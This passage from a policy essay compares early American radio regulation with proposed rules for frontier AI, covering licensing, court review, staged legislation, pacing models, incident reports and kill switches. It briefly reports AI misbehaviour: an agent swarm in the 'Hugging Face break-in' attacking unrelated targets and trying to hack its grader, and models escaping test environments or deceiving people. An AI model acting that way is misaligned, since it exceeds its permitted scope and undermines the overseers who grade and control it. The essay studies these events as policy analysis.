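| KFKB (1931) | Danger to patients and private use of the station | The first ground only |
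| KGEF (1932) | Unsupported accusations and attacks on a church | No |
| WIBO and WPCC (1933) | Fairer shares between states | No |
| Network rules (1943) | Contracts that restricted stations | No |
| ABC early renewal (2026) | Alleged discrimination | No |

The list would have kept the commission from acting on Shuler's opinions and Kimmel's jokes. It would also have prevented the network rules, which gave stations more freedom, so Congress would have to accept that the regulator could not fix every problem it found. The three bills now in Congress are already narrower than the radio standard because they target dangerous models, but much depends on how they define danger. A phrase such as "threats to national security" would restore most of the old discretion. Congress could let the regulator add new harms to the list temporarily, after publishing its evidence.

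Published reasons help courts detect a pretext. In 2019 the Supreme Court stopped the Commerce Department from adding a citizenship question to the census because the department's stated reason did not match the evidence of how it had decided. But a requirement to explain decisions does not cover a telephone call or a speech, since neither is a decision. An AI regulator should therefore also have to publish its reasons for informal requests, such as asking a developer to delay a release. The regulator could keep the details of a dangerous test secret and still disclose the harm it was worried about and the result.

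Court review has been a weak check on the commission. The 1927 Act originally let the appeals court substitute its own judgement for the commission's. In 1930 Congress confined the court to questions of law and required it to accept the commission's factual findings if substantial evidence supported them. This is why the appeals court could not save WIBO, even though it thought the station was as good as its rival. In 2024 the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies about what unclear statutes mean, but a law that expressly leaves the public interest to an agency's judgement may still give it wide latitude. Courts are also unlikely to strike down such a law as too vague. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld another broad mandate Congress had given the FCC, over telephone and internet subsidies.

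Court review can also come too late. A court let Brinkley stay on the air during his appeal but refused to do the same for Shuler, and the final ruling in Shuler's case came 22 months after his hearing. A frontier model may be out of date sooner than that. An AI law would need to set a deadline for the court, and perhaps make a block on a model's release lapse if the regulator cannot show evidence of a listed harm within a few weeks. Letting every developer release a disputed model during an appeal would be risky, especially if the model's weights can be downloaded.

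A ban on judging political content would fill a gap that the other limits leave. Radio law has had something similar since 1927, when Section 29 of the Radio Act barred censorship, but that did little for Shuler because the court took censorship to mean only screening in advance. An AI version would have to name the other ways a regulator can apply pressure, including refusals, conditions, delays and investigations. It could also require the regulator to prove that it would have acted anyway whenever a senior official had publicly complained about a model's opinions. The Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024 that officials may not use threats against private companies to suppress speech, so a developer might already have a claim, though it may prefer not to sue if it needs the regulator's approval for its next model.

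Such a ban would need an exception for manipulation, because a model that secretly steers voters is a danger as well as a political matter. The regulator could test whether the model deceives people and how strongly it changes their minds, as long as the test was the same for opinions on every side.

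## Where the comparison with radio holds and where it fails

Drawing lessons for AI from radio depends on an argument from analogy, which has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Early radio and frontier AI share certain features.
2. Those features caused what happened to radio.
3. So rules for AI that come at a similar stage will have similar effects.

The first premise is easy to support, since almost any two technologies have something in common. The second matters more, but writers who make the comparison seldom defend it.

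### What radio and AI share

Both industries outgrew the law, and people in both asked the government for help. Herbert Hoover later wrote in American Heritage that broadcasters agreed in 1922 to treat him as "an umpire" until Congress acted, regardless of their legal rights. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier" (Fortune, 2026). They asked the American government to help build the tools for slowing AI development in case that becomes necessary.

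Smaller governments also acted before Congress did. When Atchison, Kansas, passed its ordinance in 1923, the magazine Radio Broadcast, as quoted by Kirkpatrick, called it "incongruous" for a small town to do the federal government's work. Supporters of federal preemption now make a similar complaint about California.

These similarities all concern how officials, companies and legislators behave when a new industry has no suitable law. They have little to do with how radio or AI works or causes harm. The history of radio regulation is therefore better evidence about how statutes go wrong than about how much good or damage a particular AI rule would do.

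### Writers who use radio as a model

Bob Topper, a retired engineer, makes the most direct comparison in *Why we need a Federal Artificial Intelligence Commission*. He wants Congress to copy the laws of 1927 and 1934. He argues that Congress should treat knowledge in the public domain as a public asset, as it did the airwaves, and set up a commission to make AI truthful. But Congress took control of the channels because one station's use of a channel prevents another's, while training a model on a public text doesn't stop anyone else from using it. A commission that judged truthfulness would also have more power over speech than the one that closed Robert Shuler's station.

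In December 1924, Hoover asked Congress for a short bill confirming his authority over radio frequencies, power and hours, so he wanted to settle the authority at once and put off the details. The Sun Times News (2025), a local newspaper, mentions only the delay. It cites a Detroit newspaper report from the same month that Hoover wanted to delay regulation, and compares his caution to that of policymakers who now hesitate to hold back AI.

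Universities, churches and civic groups ran about a third of stations in the mid-1920s. In TIME's *Today’s Media Landscape Took Root a Century Ago*, the historian Bruce Schulman argues that an alliance between officials and large companies then gave commercial broadcasters control of the airwaves for generations. He thinks Americans could have chosen differently. He mentions AI only briefly, as a reason to remember the period, and does not claim that AI will develop the same way.

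Tom Wheeler, who oversaw more than three million licences as FCC chairman, considers radio licensing mostly a warning in *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (Brookings, 2024). The government had expected broadcasting licences to bring diversity and competition as well as clear reception, but the industry got those expectations weakened or removed. Sam Altman had proposed an agency, safety standards and licences for the most capable AI models. Wheeler would keep the agency, apply the standards to everyone and drop the licences.

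Wheeler's model for a standard is the FCC's approval of electrical devices. A talking Elmo doll had to keep its radio emissions within limits, but the FCC did not regulate its design, and any number of rival dolls could pass. Manufacturers must meet such limits before selling a device, so his objection applies more to permissions that shut out competitors than to safety checks before release. The doll is an easier case than AI in one respect, because a laboratory can measure its emissions in an afternoon.

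Robert Reich, a former American labour secretary, recommends Hoover's methods in the Milwaukee Independent, though his example is electricity rather than radio. Hoover brought together engineers, scientists and other experts to agree on standards for plugs, wires and fuses that nobody owned and anyone could use. Reich would have similar panels write voluntary standards for AI. Plug makers had good reason to comply because a plug that fits no socket is worthless, whereas an AI developer that skips a safety standard may still have an excellent product. Reich seems to recognise this, since companies that ignored his standards would lose intellectual property protection or have their products banned. These penalties would make the standards binding rules, which Hoover never had for radio.

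### What caused the outcomes in radio

Britain is the best evidence against the second premise in its simple form. It had the same technology and an even older statute, but it avoided the American breakdown because the Post Office could refuse a licence. Rapid growth and an outdated law were therefore not enough to cause a breakdown, and each of the main American outcomes had more specific causes.

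| Outcome | Main causes | Present in frontier AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of federal control in 1926 | A statute that gave officials too little discretion, and a company willing to defy them | Partly, since officials rely on requests and a disputed export power |
| Decline of small stations after 1927 | Too few channels, and expensive hearings | The expense, but not the shortage of channels |
| A licensing system that lasted for decades | Free and valuable licences, whose owners defended them | Only if a law creates similar permissions |

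Timing alone explains none of these. If Congress had passed the 1927 Act in 1923, it would have had fewer stations to accommodate, but there would still have been too few channels and the licences would still have been free. The argument therefore supports a narrower conclusion, that an early AI rule should have effects like those of a radio rule only where the same causes are present.

### Channels and copies

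AI has no equivalent to radio's limit of 96 channels, so the main reason Congress gave for licensing radio does not apply to it. This weakens the case for an early system of exclusive permissions.

The ease of copying a model strengthens the case for safety checks before release. Wheeler expects licensing to produce "pirate AI", built from free open models, much as cheap transmitters produced pirate radio. One pirate station that the FCC closed in his time was a laptop connected to a transmitter in a Brooklyn attic. FCC officials can find such stations by driving around with equipment that traces their signals. A copied model running on a private computer emits no such signal, so pirate AI would be much harder to catch. If a model is dangerous enough to need control, the state has to act before the developer publishes it.

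AI does have other kinds of shortages. Brookings' *Governing the AI transition* (2026) describes the industry as a stack of chips, cloud computing, models and applications, in which a company that controls one layer can shut rivals out of the next. That supports early rules against unfair refusals to supply. But this kind of shortage may ease without a regulator, because manufacturers can build more chips, whereas adding channels to the broadcast band meant widening it.

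### Hidden and lasting harm

Radio interference was audible and reversible, so Congress lost little by waiting for evidence. Some AI harms are hidden or permanent, and this difference favours early rules more than any other. It supports reporting duties for hidden harms and checks before release for permanent ones.

A weakness of the argument is that a legislature acting before any visible harm must rely on forecasts. Radio gives little guidance on how far to trust those forecasts, because engineers already understood its worst problem.

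### Foreign competitors

American law reached nearly every station that Americans listened to, with exceptions such as John Brinkley's broadcasts from Mexico. Closing a station in Chicago mostly sent its audience to another American one. But if a rule delays an American AI developer, its customers may turn to a foreign company that faces no such rule. This is a reason against early rules that hold up development or release, but a much weaker one against a duty to report incidents, which takes a developer little time.

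### A few large developers

The Federal Radio Commission had to deal with 732 stations, while there are only a few leading AI developers. Officials can examine each developer separately, and a late rule would disrupt fewer companies than the 1927 Act did. This weakens one argument for regulating early, that each year of delay adds more businesses that a rule would disrupt.

They do not remove the companies' incentive to race. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains that the companies might all be better off slowing down together, but each does better by carrying on, whatever the others do. Altman said that the Hugging Face break-in had forced OpenAI to pause its training, and that developers might have to pace their work so that society could prepare. A company that slows down alone gives its rivals an advantage, so even willing companies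 need some assurance that the others will slow down too. A binding rule can provide that assurance, and does so best if it is adopted before one company has pulled far ahead and has more to lose by slowing down.

### How fast each technology moved

Hoover recalled that 60 stations served 600,000 receivers at the end of 1921. By the second radio conference, in March 1923, there were 538 stations and 1.5 million receivers, according to *Hoover and the Growth of Radio* (Schwartz, 2026). The number of stations had grown ninefold in about 15 months, doubling roughly every five months.

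The best-known measure of AI's progress in 2026 is ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test that the ARC Prize Foundation launched in March. Frontier models scored under 1 per cent at launch, while people could solve all of its environments. In November OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70.3 per cent on the standard setup and 100 per cent on a setup adapted for OpenAI's models.

The station count shows how quickly people took up a technology whose basic use stayed the same, since a station in 1923 did much what KDKA had done in 1920. The AI test scores show the technology itself gaining abilities. A broadcasting law passed in 1923 would still have described broadcasting in 1927, but a law based on what AI models could do in March 2026 might have been out of date by November. Rapid progress makes waiting riskier, but it also makes detailed rules go out of date sooner.

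In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, emphasises the risks of waiting. He compares political institutions to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello. He points out that four years earlier AI could barely write a sensible line of code, and that it now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies.

### Amodei's case for slowing down

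In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to make their models more capable at a slower pace, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. This process, called recursive self-improvement, could advance AI faster than people learn to understand and control it. He was also alarmed by the Hugging Face break-in, in which a swarm of agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

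Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of the time were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling stronger ones. Researchers can learn much more from present models, and he believes an extra year or two of research would greatly reduce the danger. His argument adds a step to the Collingridge dilemma, which is to slow the technology so that people can learn enough about it before it becomes too hard to control. Nobody proposed that for radio. Congress learned about broadcasting while it waited, but waiting did nothing to slow the growth in the number of stations.

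Amodei's plan starts with outside evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. Anthropic promised to accept them whatever its rivals did. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, with government help. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. In *‘All Together Now’ in AI*, the technology commentator Parekh (2026) reports that Amodei prefers limits tied to what a model can do over limits on training compute, which he considers easier to game. For example, a model able to escape from the usual isolated test environments would need certified evidence of its alignment before release.

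Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed within a day, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia opposed a slowdown. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Congress legislate for pacing in general and for risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. He still called a full pause infeasible and undesirable.

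In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but is troubled that the warning came from Anthropic, which was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A leading company may gain if everyone slows down, as an established station gained when Hoover stopped issuing licences. That possible gain is a reason for someone other than Anthropic to set the pace, but it does not show that the present pace is safe.

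### Koonin's case against development rules

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former under secretary for science at the Department of Energy, had set out the main obstacles three months earlier in *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin, 2026). He accepts rules on how people use AI, in hiring or medicine for example, but gives three reasons for doubting that any government can control the development of more capable models.

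The first is verification. A data centre that trains a dangerous model looks much like one that forecasts the weather, whereas a nuclear weapon requires factories and materials that inspectors can look for. The second is national self-interest, because AI brings military as well as economic power, so a country that signed a treaty would be tempted to cheat. The third is that AI is already useful. Doctors, farmers and teachers would lose from restraint, and he expects them to wear down any government that tried to maintain it.

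The argument about verification is weaker for the largest models than for small ones. Koonin's example is a model with 70 billion parameters, trained on rented computers. With 15 trillion tokens of training data, it would take about

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion = 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations

This is below the EU's threshold and about a sixteenth of California's. The largest training runs need so many chips and so much electricity that few companies could attempt one unnoticed. But Koonin's point will become stronger if better methods let developers build dangerous models with less computation.

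His argument about self-interest is harder to answer. He thinks that if a rule slows only Western developers, they will lose their lead. Amodei partly agrees, since by Parekh's account he accepts that democratic countries can slow down only as far as their lead allows. If that lead were six months, they would need China's cooperation to gain the extra year or two Amodei hopes for.

The two men are closer on domestic oversight. Both want outsiders to see inside the laboratories, and both cite bank supervision as a model. Koonin would require developers to keep records of capabilities, safety tests and incidents for a government body to inspect, but he opposes requiring approval before release. He also wants public money for defences against AI attacks and for research into how models work, and he supports narrow treaties on uses such as designing biological weapons. He published before the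 Hugging Face break-in, which showed that an American company's own experiments could cause trouble at home, a danger that a domestic rule can address whatever other countries do.

Radio cannot settle their disagreement. American law controlled who could transmit and on what terms, but it did not limit how fast engineers could improve their equipment. The radio record is therefore relevant to rules on releasing and using AI models, but it offers almost no evidence about slowing their development.

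### Steamboats and red flags

Other technologies can show whether radio was unusual. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (Lindsey, 2026), a law student's comparison of several, begins with steamboats, which Congress needed three attempts to regulate.

In April 1838 the boilers of the steamboat *Moselle* exploded at Cincinnati, leaving about 150 people dead or missing, and Congress passed a safety law that July. It required inspections and "suitable" lifeboats but did not define what was safe. Local judges chose the inspectors, who had to understand steamboats but have no financial interest in building them, and few people met both conditions. In July 1852 at least 70 people died on the *Henry Clay*, which had been racing a rival on the Hudson with about 500 passengers and two lifeboats. Congress passed a second law 33 days later, with exact rules for boilers and licences for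 pilots and engineers. Enforcement stayed local, and in 1865 more than 1,700 people died on the *Sultana*, an overloaded boat with a badly repaired boiler. Congress did not create a national inspection service, which could also limit passenger numbers, until 1871.

Lindsey concludes that AI laws should be specific and centrally enforced. Specific rules suited steamboat boilers because inspectors could test them by filling them with water under pressure, and because Congress had decades of accidents to study. They suited radio badly in 1912, when nobody knew what its main use would be. The steamboat case also qualifies the lesson from Britain, since an early grant of discretion needs a competent agency to use it. Both the 1838 steamboat law and the British act of 1904 gave officials wide discretion, but the Post Office was a single experienced body, whereas the steamboat inspectors worked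 separately and often knew too little.

Britain's Locomotive Act of 1865 is the standard example of regulating too early. It limited vehicles not powered by animals to four miles an hour in the country and two in towns, and required someone to walk at least 60 yards ahead with a red flag. Parliament had in mind steam engines of 12 to 14 tons, which had already killed people on narrow roads. But the Act covered all vehicles not powered by animals, so it also applied to the light motor cars that appeared in the 1880s. Parliament dropped the flag requirement and raised the limit to 14 miles an hour in 1896.

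Many writers blame the Act for Britain's loss of an early lead in cars, though Lindsey says he does not try to prove this. The damage probably took less time than the usual account implies, because petrol cars existed for only about the last ten of the Act's 31 years. The Act defined vehicles so broadly that it controlled machines its drafters had never seen, which is the opposite of the mistake in the American law of 1912, whose description of radio was too narrow to control broadcasting.

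Meat inspection, another of Lindsey's cases, tests whether incumbents benefit from regulation only when permissions are scarce. The largest American packers first opposed federal inspection, then supported it in 1906 once customers had lost confidence in their products and taxpayers were to pay the inspectors. Some historians argue that the other costs of compliance fell hardest on small packers. If they are right, a safety rule that admits everyone who passes, as Wheeler's standards would, can still favour large companies.

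### The Telecommunications Act of 1996

Congress amended the 1934 Act heavily in 1996, while communications were moving from analogue to digital technology. It let telephone and cable companies enter each other's markets and told the FCC to stop established companies from blocking new ones. The FCC carried out more than 100 rulemakings and other actions. Brookings concludes from this that legislators should regulate how powerful companies behave, because legislators cannot predict the technology.

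The results support this only in part. The Act avoided the error of 1912 because it did not depend on a forecast of which technology would win. But ownership in broadcasting became much more concentrated, and mergers reunited much of the old AT&T telephone company. Congress chose sensibly what to regulate but still did not get the lasting competition it wanted. The essay also argues that open access for competitors has to come before safety audits. This does not follow, because an auditor can inspect a developer's model without rivals having any right to use it.

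### Choosing a history to fit a conclusion

People can easily choose a history to suit their views, as they do with electricity. Reich uses it to recommend common safety standards for AI, while The Spectator Australia argues that industrial countries were right not to regulate electricity comprehensively and should treat AI the same way. Both can be correct about the past, because countries regulated plugs and wiring without passing one law for electricity as a whole. Koonin mentions a similar split over nuclear arms control, which the historian Niall Ferguson uses to recommend an AI agreement with China and Koonin uses to argue that such an agreement would fail.

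The time radio regulation took depends on which events are counted, so people can choose dates to argue either that governments are slow or that they can safely be slow. VideoAge International repeats figures from a New York Times chart in which American regulation took 4 years to arrive for nuclear energy, 20 for radio and 60 for railways. The 1927 Act came just over six years after KDKA's first regular broadcasts. Measured from Guglielmo Marconi's first patent application in 1896, the 1912 Act took 16 years and the 1927 Act took 31.

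People also tend to cite disasters. *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet* (Coyne, 2026), for example, treats the weak early attempts to control junk email as a warning for AI. People rarely write cautionary tales about technologies that went unregulated and did little harm, so a collection of famous cases will exaggerate the danger of waiting. The red flag law is remembered because it was absurd, so citing it exaggerates the danger of regulating early.

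*Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, examines nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and finds no perfect match for AI. International controls like those on nuclear technology might suit AI if it is very dangerous, expensive to build and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. If AI poses little risk, the looser governance of the internet might be enough. The choice of precedent therefore depends on what AI turns out to be like, and people disagree about that.

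Both sides of the debate over early rules can also cite radio. Supporters can point to the interference of 1926, and opponents can point to the statute of 1912. Comparing one cause at a time, such as the cost of hearings or the shortage of channels, leaves less room to pick the episode that suits one's position.

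## When to fix which parts of the law

A legislature that can set the parts of a law at different times has to decide which can wait. Waiting gives legislators time to learn about the technology and write a better rule, but people go without the rule's protection in the meantime. Simple arithmetic shows when one effect outweighs the other. The figures are illustrative, not estimates of any real danger.

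### The price of waiting and the price of error

Suppose an AI accident that does damage H has a chance h of happening each year, and a rule would prevent a share e of the expected damage. If a legislature waits T years to adopt the rule, it fails to prevent expected damage of e × h × H × T.

Acting early also has a price, because legislators who know less are more likely to get the rule wrong. Let q1 be the chance that a rule made now is wrong, and q2 the chance that a rule made after the wait is wrong. A wrong rule costs C a year until somebody corrects it. If the chance of correction is r each year, the mistake lasts 1/r years on average and costs C/r in total. Acting now therefore beats waiting when

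e × h × H × T > (q1 − q2) × C ÷ r

Put the damage at $400 billion, its yearly chance at 5 per cent and the share that the rule prevents at one half. A wait of two years then costs, in billions of dollars,

0.5 × 0.05 × 400 × 2 = 20

Suppose also that the early rule is 30 percentage points more likely to be wrong, and that a wrong rule costs $10 billion a year. If mistakes last 20 years on average (r = 0.05), the price of acting early is

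0.3 × 10 ÷ 0.05 = 60

and if they last three years (r = 1/3), it is

0.3 × 10 ÷ (1/3) = 9

The legislature should wait in the first case and act in the second, even though the danger is the same in both and legislators know equally little. Waiting and acting are equally good when mistakes last a little under seven years. Radio regulation included decisions on both sides of that threshold. The FCC replaced the first FM band after four and a half years, while Congress did not allow auctions until 66 years after the Radio Act of 1927.

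The answer also depends on how much legislators would learn by waiting. If they would know no more in two years than they do today, q1 equals q2, the right-hand side is zero, and delay has no benefit. Waiting makes most sense for decisions that depend on technical facts researchers are about to establish, and much less sense for decisions such as which department should receive incident reports.

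### Permanent harm, bargaining power and lapsed rules

The formula treats an accident as a fixed loss, which suits a hacked company better than a pandemic. Permanent harm continues long after legislators could have corrected a wrong rule. In 1974, the economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher showed that an irreversible decision should face a stricter test than an ordinary comparison of expected costs and benefits, because people can't use what they learn later to change it. Their example was the development of wild land. For AI, their argument supports early rules where the harm would be permanent, but also caution about adopting rules that would themselves be permanent.

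Delay can also weaken the rule that a legislature eventually passes. Suppose that during the two-year wait the companies become strong enough to bargain the rule down, so that for its first ten years it prevents 40 per cent of the expected damage instead of 50. This costs

0.1 × 0.05 × 400 × 10 = 20

which is as much as the protection lost during the wait itself.

*Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen, 2025) gives another reason why a late rule may achieve less. Lockdowns and border closures work best before a disease has spread, when officials know least about it. The same could be true of interventions on AI systems that spread fast and connect to many other systems, so the case for strong intervention might weaken as the evidence improves. The comparison works better for a model that people have already downloaded than for one that runs only on its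 developer's computers, where an order to stop can work at any time.

The formula also assumes that every change to a rule corrects a mistake, but a rule that is easy to correct is also easy to scrap when it is right. President Biden's reporting order lasted less than 15 months. In the example, a rule that was scrapped after 15 months would give protection worth 12.5 instead of 20. It would still be worth making, because the harm from its extra errors would be only 0.3 × 10 × 1.25 = 3.75, but it would lose a third of its benefit.

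### Economic models of pacing

Recent economic work starts from a different question, which is how fast companies should develop AI and why they go faster than that. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies that divide their computing power between customers, research into stronger models, and safety research. The period he studies begins when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. At any moment the danger of a catastrophe is

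(danger from the present model + danger from the speed of advance) × exp(−S)

where exp is the exponential function and S is the stock of safety knowledge. A year of safety research at the normal rate adds about 1.03 to S and so cuts all later danger to exp(−1.03), or 36 per cent of what it would have been. Slower progress therefore has a benefit and a cost. The companies reach each level of capability knowing more about safety, but they also spend longer at each level.

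In Gan's model, racing companies get through the period in 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Under a rule that fixes the same research share for all of them, they take 69 months, and the chance falls to 4.1 per cent. The 18 months and the 75 per cent are assumptions that Gan borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The size of the gap and the explanation for it come from the model. A company that speeds up improves its odds of winning the market but bears only part of the extra danger it creates. The contest for the market accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk, or 44 per cent if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent rather than 75.

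If one company slows down alone, its rivals slow only part of the way, so the industry gets only part of the benefit of a common rule. The White House accord of September 2026 does not slow the race in the model, because it provides for safety audits but does not limit speed. Requiring every company to spend 25 per cent of its computing power on safety research, up from 5, would reduce the chance of catastrophe only to 53.6 per cent.

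Gan also finds that companies would slow to the coordinated pace if they all published their research findings immediately, since none could then get ahead. He concedes that real open-source releases fall well short of this because they come late, companies keep some of their research private, and foreign rivals can read what they publish.

The simple formula assumes that AI advances at the same speed whatever the legislature does. But a rule on pace would slow AI and give researchers time to learn, which is what Dario Amodei hopes for. The formula also spreads the danger evenly over the years. The companies in Gan's model take about 15 months to get halfway and only three months to do the rest, and three-quarters of the danger falls in those last three months. If real development is anything like this, waiting adds little danger for a while and then suddenly adds a lot, so a quiet year is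 poor evidence that another year's delay would be safe.

However, the model cannot establish when Congress should act. Its common rule maximises the companies' joint payoff and leaves out customers and most of the other people whom a catastrophe would hurt. The model also assumes that the danger ends when the period does. If safety research produced no useful knowledge, slowing down could add to the danger by prolonging exposure to risky AI models. When the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 per cent, the model no longer explains why companies would race as hard as it assumes.

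Two related models are more directly relevant to the order in which to introduce rules. Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh study two firms under a shared risk of disaster and find, in Gan's summary, that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide what their systems can do. That is a reason to require disclosure before limiting speed. Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman (2024) study how quickly an economy should adopt a risky technology while still learning about its risks. They find that if the possible damage grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress calls for slower adoption.

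### Laws in stages

All of these models allow a legislature to settle different parts of a law at different times. In staged rule-making, legislators settle some parts immediately and set dates or conditions for settling the rest.

Some laws have stages even if their drafters did not intend them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework presents duties as a list when they really form a sequence with unstated prerequisites. The blueprint's evaluations of severe risks, comparable transparency reports and outside audits all rely on methods that do not yet exist. If Congress imposed all these duties at once, companies would be required to do some things that nobody yet knows how to do.

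Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal made the stages explicit in the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025). Their bill would start with a testing programme in the Energy Department, so that Congress could base later decisions on evidence. MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence, notes with approval in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that the department would have 360 days to recommend a permanent system of oversight, which might include licensing or a new agency. The second stage is the weak point because Congress could receive the recommendation and do nothing.

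### Authority

Legislators do not need to know how models work in order to decide who should regulate them. Suppose that two more years of study would lower the chance of choosing the wrong regulator by only five percentage points. Even if a bad choice lasted 20 years and cost $10 billion a year, the price of choosing early would be

0.05 × 10 × 20 = 10

or half the cost of waiting in the example. An early start also gives the regulator time to hire. The Federal Radio Commission had no engineering division of its own for nearly a year and a half, and an AI regulator would have to compete for staff with some of the richest companies in the world.

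The main argument against choosing early is that early choices tend to become permanent, as the commission's supposedly one-year term did. A vague grant of power is worse, because later officials can use it for purposes Congress never considered. These are reasons to limit the regulator's powers, and they do not weaken if Congress waits.

Another objection is that an early law may be weak and take the place of a better one. In October 2026 Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argued that the bill was much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it already was. Hashim feared that passing the bill would prevent stronger regulation for some time.

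The historical record is mixed on whether weak measures delay stronger ones. Hoover thought his voluntary system had delayed a radio law. But Congress passed a stronger steamboat law 14 years after the first, and it followed its interim joint resolution on radio of December 1926 with a full radio law within three months. A weak law does the most harm when it also stops others from acting. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) judged the Great American AI Act the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier safety, but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it displaced so much state law. If states may go further, a weak federal law does much less harm, since the states can fill its gaps and give Congress something to copy.

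### Incident reports

A reporting duty prevents little harm by itself, but it is cheap and easy to change. Suppose it prevents 5 per cent of the expected damage and costs $1 billion a year if Congress designs it badly. Over two years, its protection is worth 0.05 × 0.05 × 400 × 2 = $2 billion. If mistakes last three years, the expected cost of acting early is 0.3 × 1 × 3 = $0.9 billion, so the duty is worth having now. If they last 20 years, the expected cost rises to $6 billion, which is more than the protection is worth. Even a reporting duty therefore needs a regulator that can revise it.

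The calculation leaves out the best reason for early reporting, which is that officials learn from reports how models fail. Legislators who wait two years without those reports may learn little in that time.

An early definition may leave out the incidents that turn out to matter, as California's did when it tied loss of control to death or injury. Legislators can learn from this, as a later federal draft shows. The July version of the FRONTIER Act listed loss of control as a critical incident in its own right, along with the theft of a model's weights and some kinds of deception by a model, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026). A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be much more likely to qualify under that version than under California's definition.

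Reports also depend on people willing to make them. *Congress moves at tech pace*, an essay on the same bill, points out that any member of the public, including a company's employees, could submit a confidential report, but that the sponsors had dropped the whistleblower protections in their earlier draft. An employee could therefore lose their job for reporting a danger. Protecting whistleblowers requires no knowledge of future models, so there is little reason to postpone it.

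### Emergency powers

The power to issue emergency orders is the only part of a law that can stop a permanent harm nobody foresaw, which is the strongest reason to have it early. A wrong order can be expensive, but only while it lasts. If stopping a safe model costs $10 billion a year, an order that lapses after 30 days costs about $0.8 billion, while one that lasts three years costs $30 billion. A short time limit suits this power because officials can issue another order if one lapses while the danger is real.

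The government stopped two models in June 2026 without a new statute, which is one argument against hurrying to pass one. But it acted under export law, through a letter whose legality no court ever tested. A statute could state the grounds for an order, require published reasons and give the company a quick hearing. An official could still abuse the power by threatening a company to influence its models' output, but waiting for Congress to act does not remove that danger while officials can send letters like the one in June.

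An order to stop a model is useless if its developer cannot carry it out. In July 2026 Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed a separate bill, the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut down those systems, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). Congress could impose this duty before anybody agrees on how to measure a model's safety, but the duty would do little about models whose weights people have already downloaded.

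### Technical demands

The case for waiting is strongest for exact safety requirements. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Washington Examiner opinion article, supports licensing private verifiers but admits that the necessary tests do not exist. Researchers can attack a model and learn a good deal from the results, but they still "can't say when we've tested enough to call a system safe". They will also have to rebuild the tests as models gain new abilities. A test written into a statute today would therefore probably be wrong within a few years, and only Congress could change it.

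Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and more than a dozen other organisations argued against waiting in a September letter to the Senate. They asked for binding government standards because companies had repeatedly released products that endangered users and had not been open about losing control of unreleased models. They also asked for compulsory independent audits. If Congress sets no standards until the science is ready, the companies will keep writing their own, and they have little commercial reason to speed up the science.

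The two positions are compatible if Congress makes testing compulsory early and leaves the content of the tests to the regulator. Companies would then have to submit their models to the best tests available, while officials revised the list of required tests. The requirement would also give people a reason to develop better tests. The Washington Examiner article notes that much of the strongest independent work comes from a few small groups, such as METR and Apollo Research, which depend on whatever access they can negotiate. A legal duty to test would give these groups both access and customers.

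However, a statute that leaves some details for later needs to set a date for settling them. The EU left the details of its rules for high-risk AI to standards bodies, and when those bodies missed their deadlines, it postponed the rules too. A statute can guard against this by naming a simpler test that applies if the better one isn't ready by then.

Congress would do best to decide whom a law covers and how long it lasts when it decides what the law requires. It can name the largest developers at once and let the regulator add others that build equally dangerous models by cheaper methods. Kolt and colleagues found that most prominent AI frameworks have some procedure for changing the rules, but none specifies what kind of evidence should lead to a change. They do not consider this entirely a fault, because nobody can list every contingency in advance. Still, a statute could require a review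 after certain events, such as a serious incident that none of the required tests had predicted. This would be more useful than a fixed date, because several generations of models might appear within five years.

### FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI

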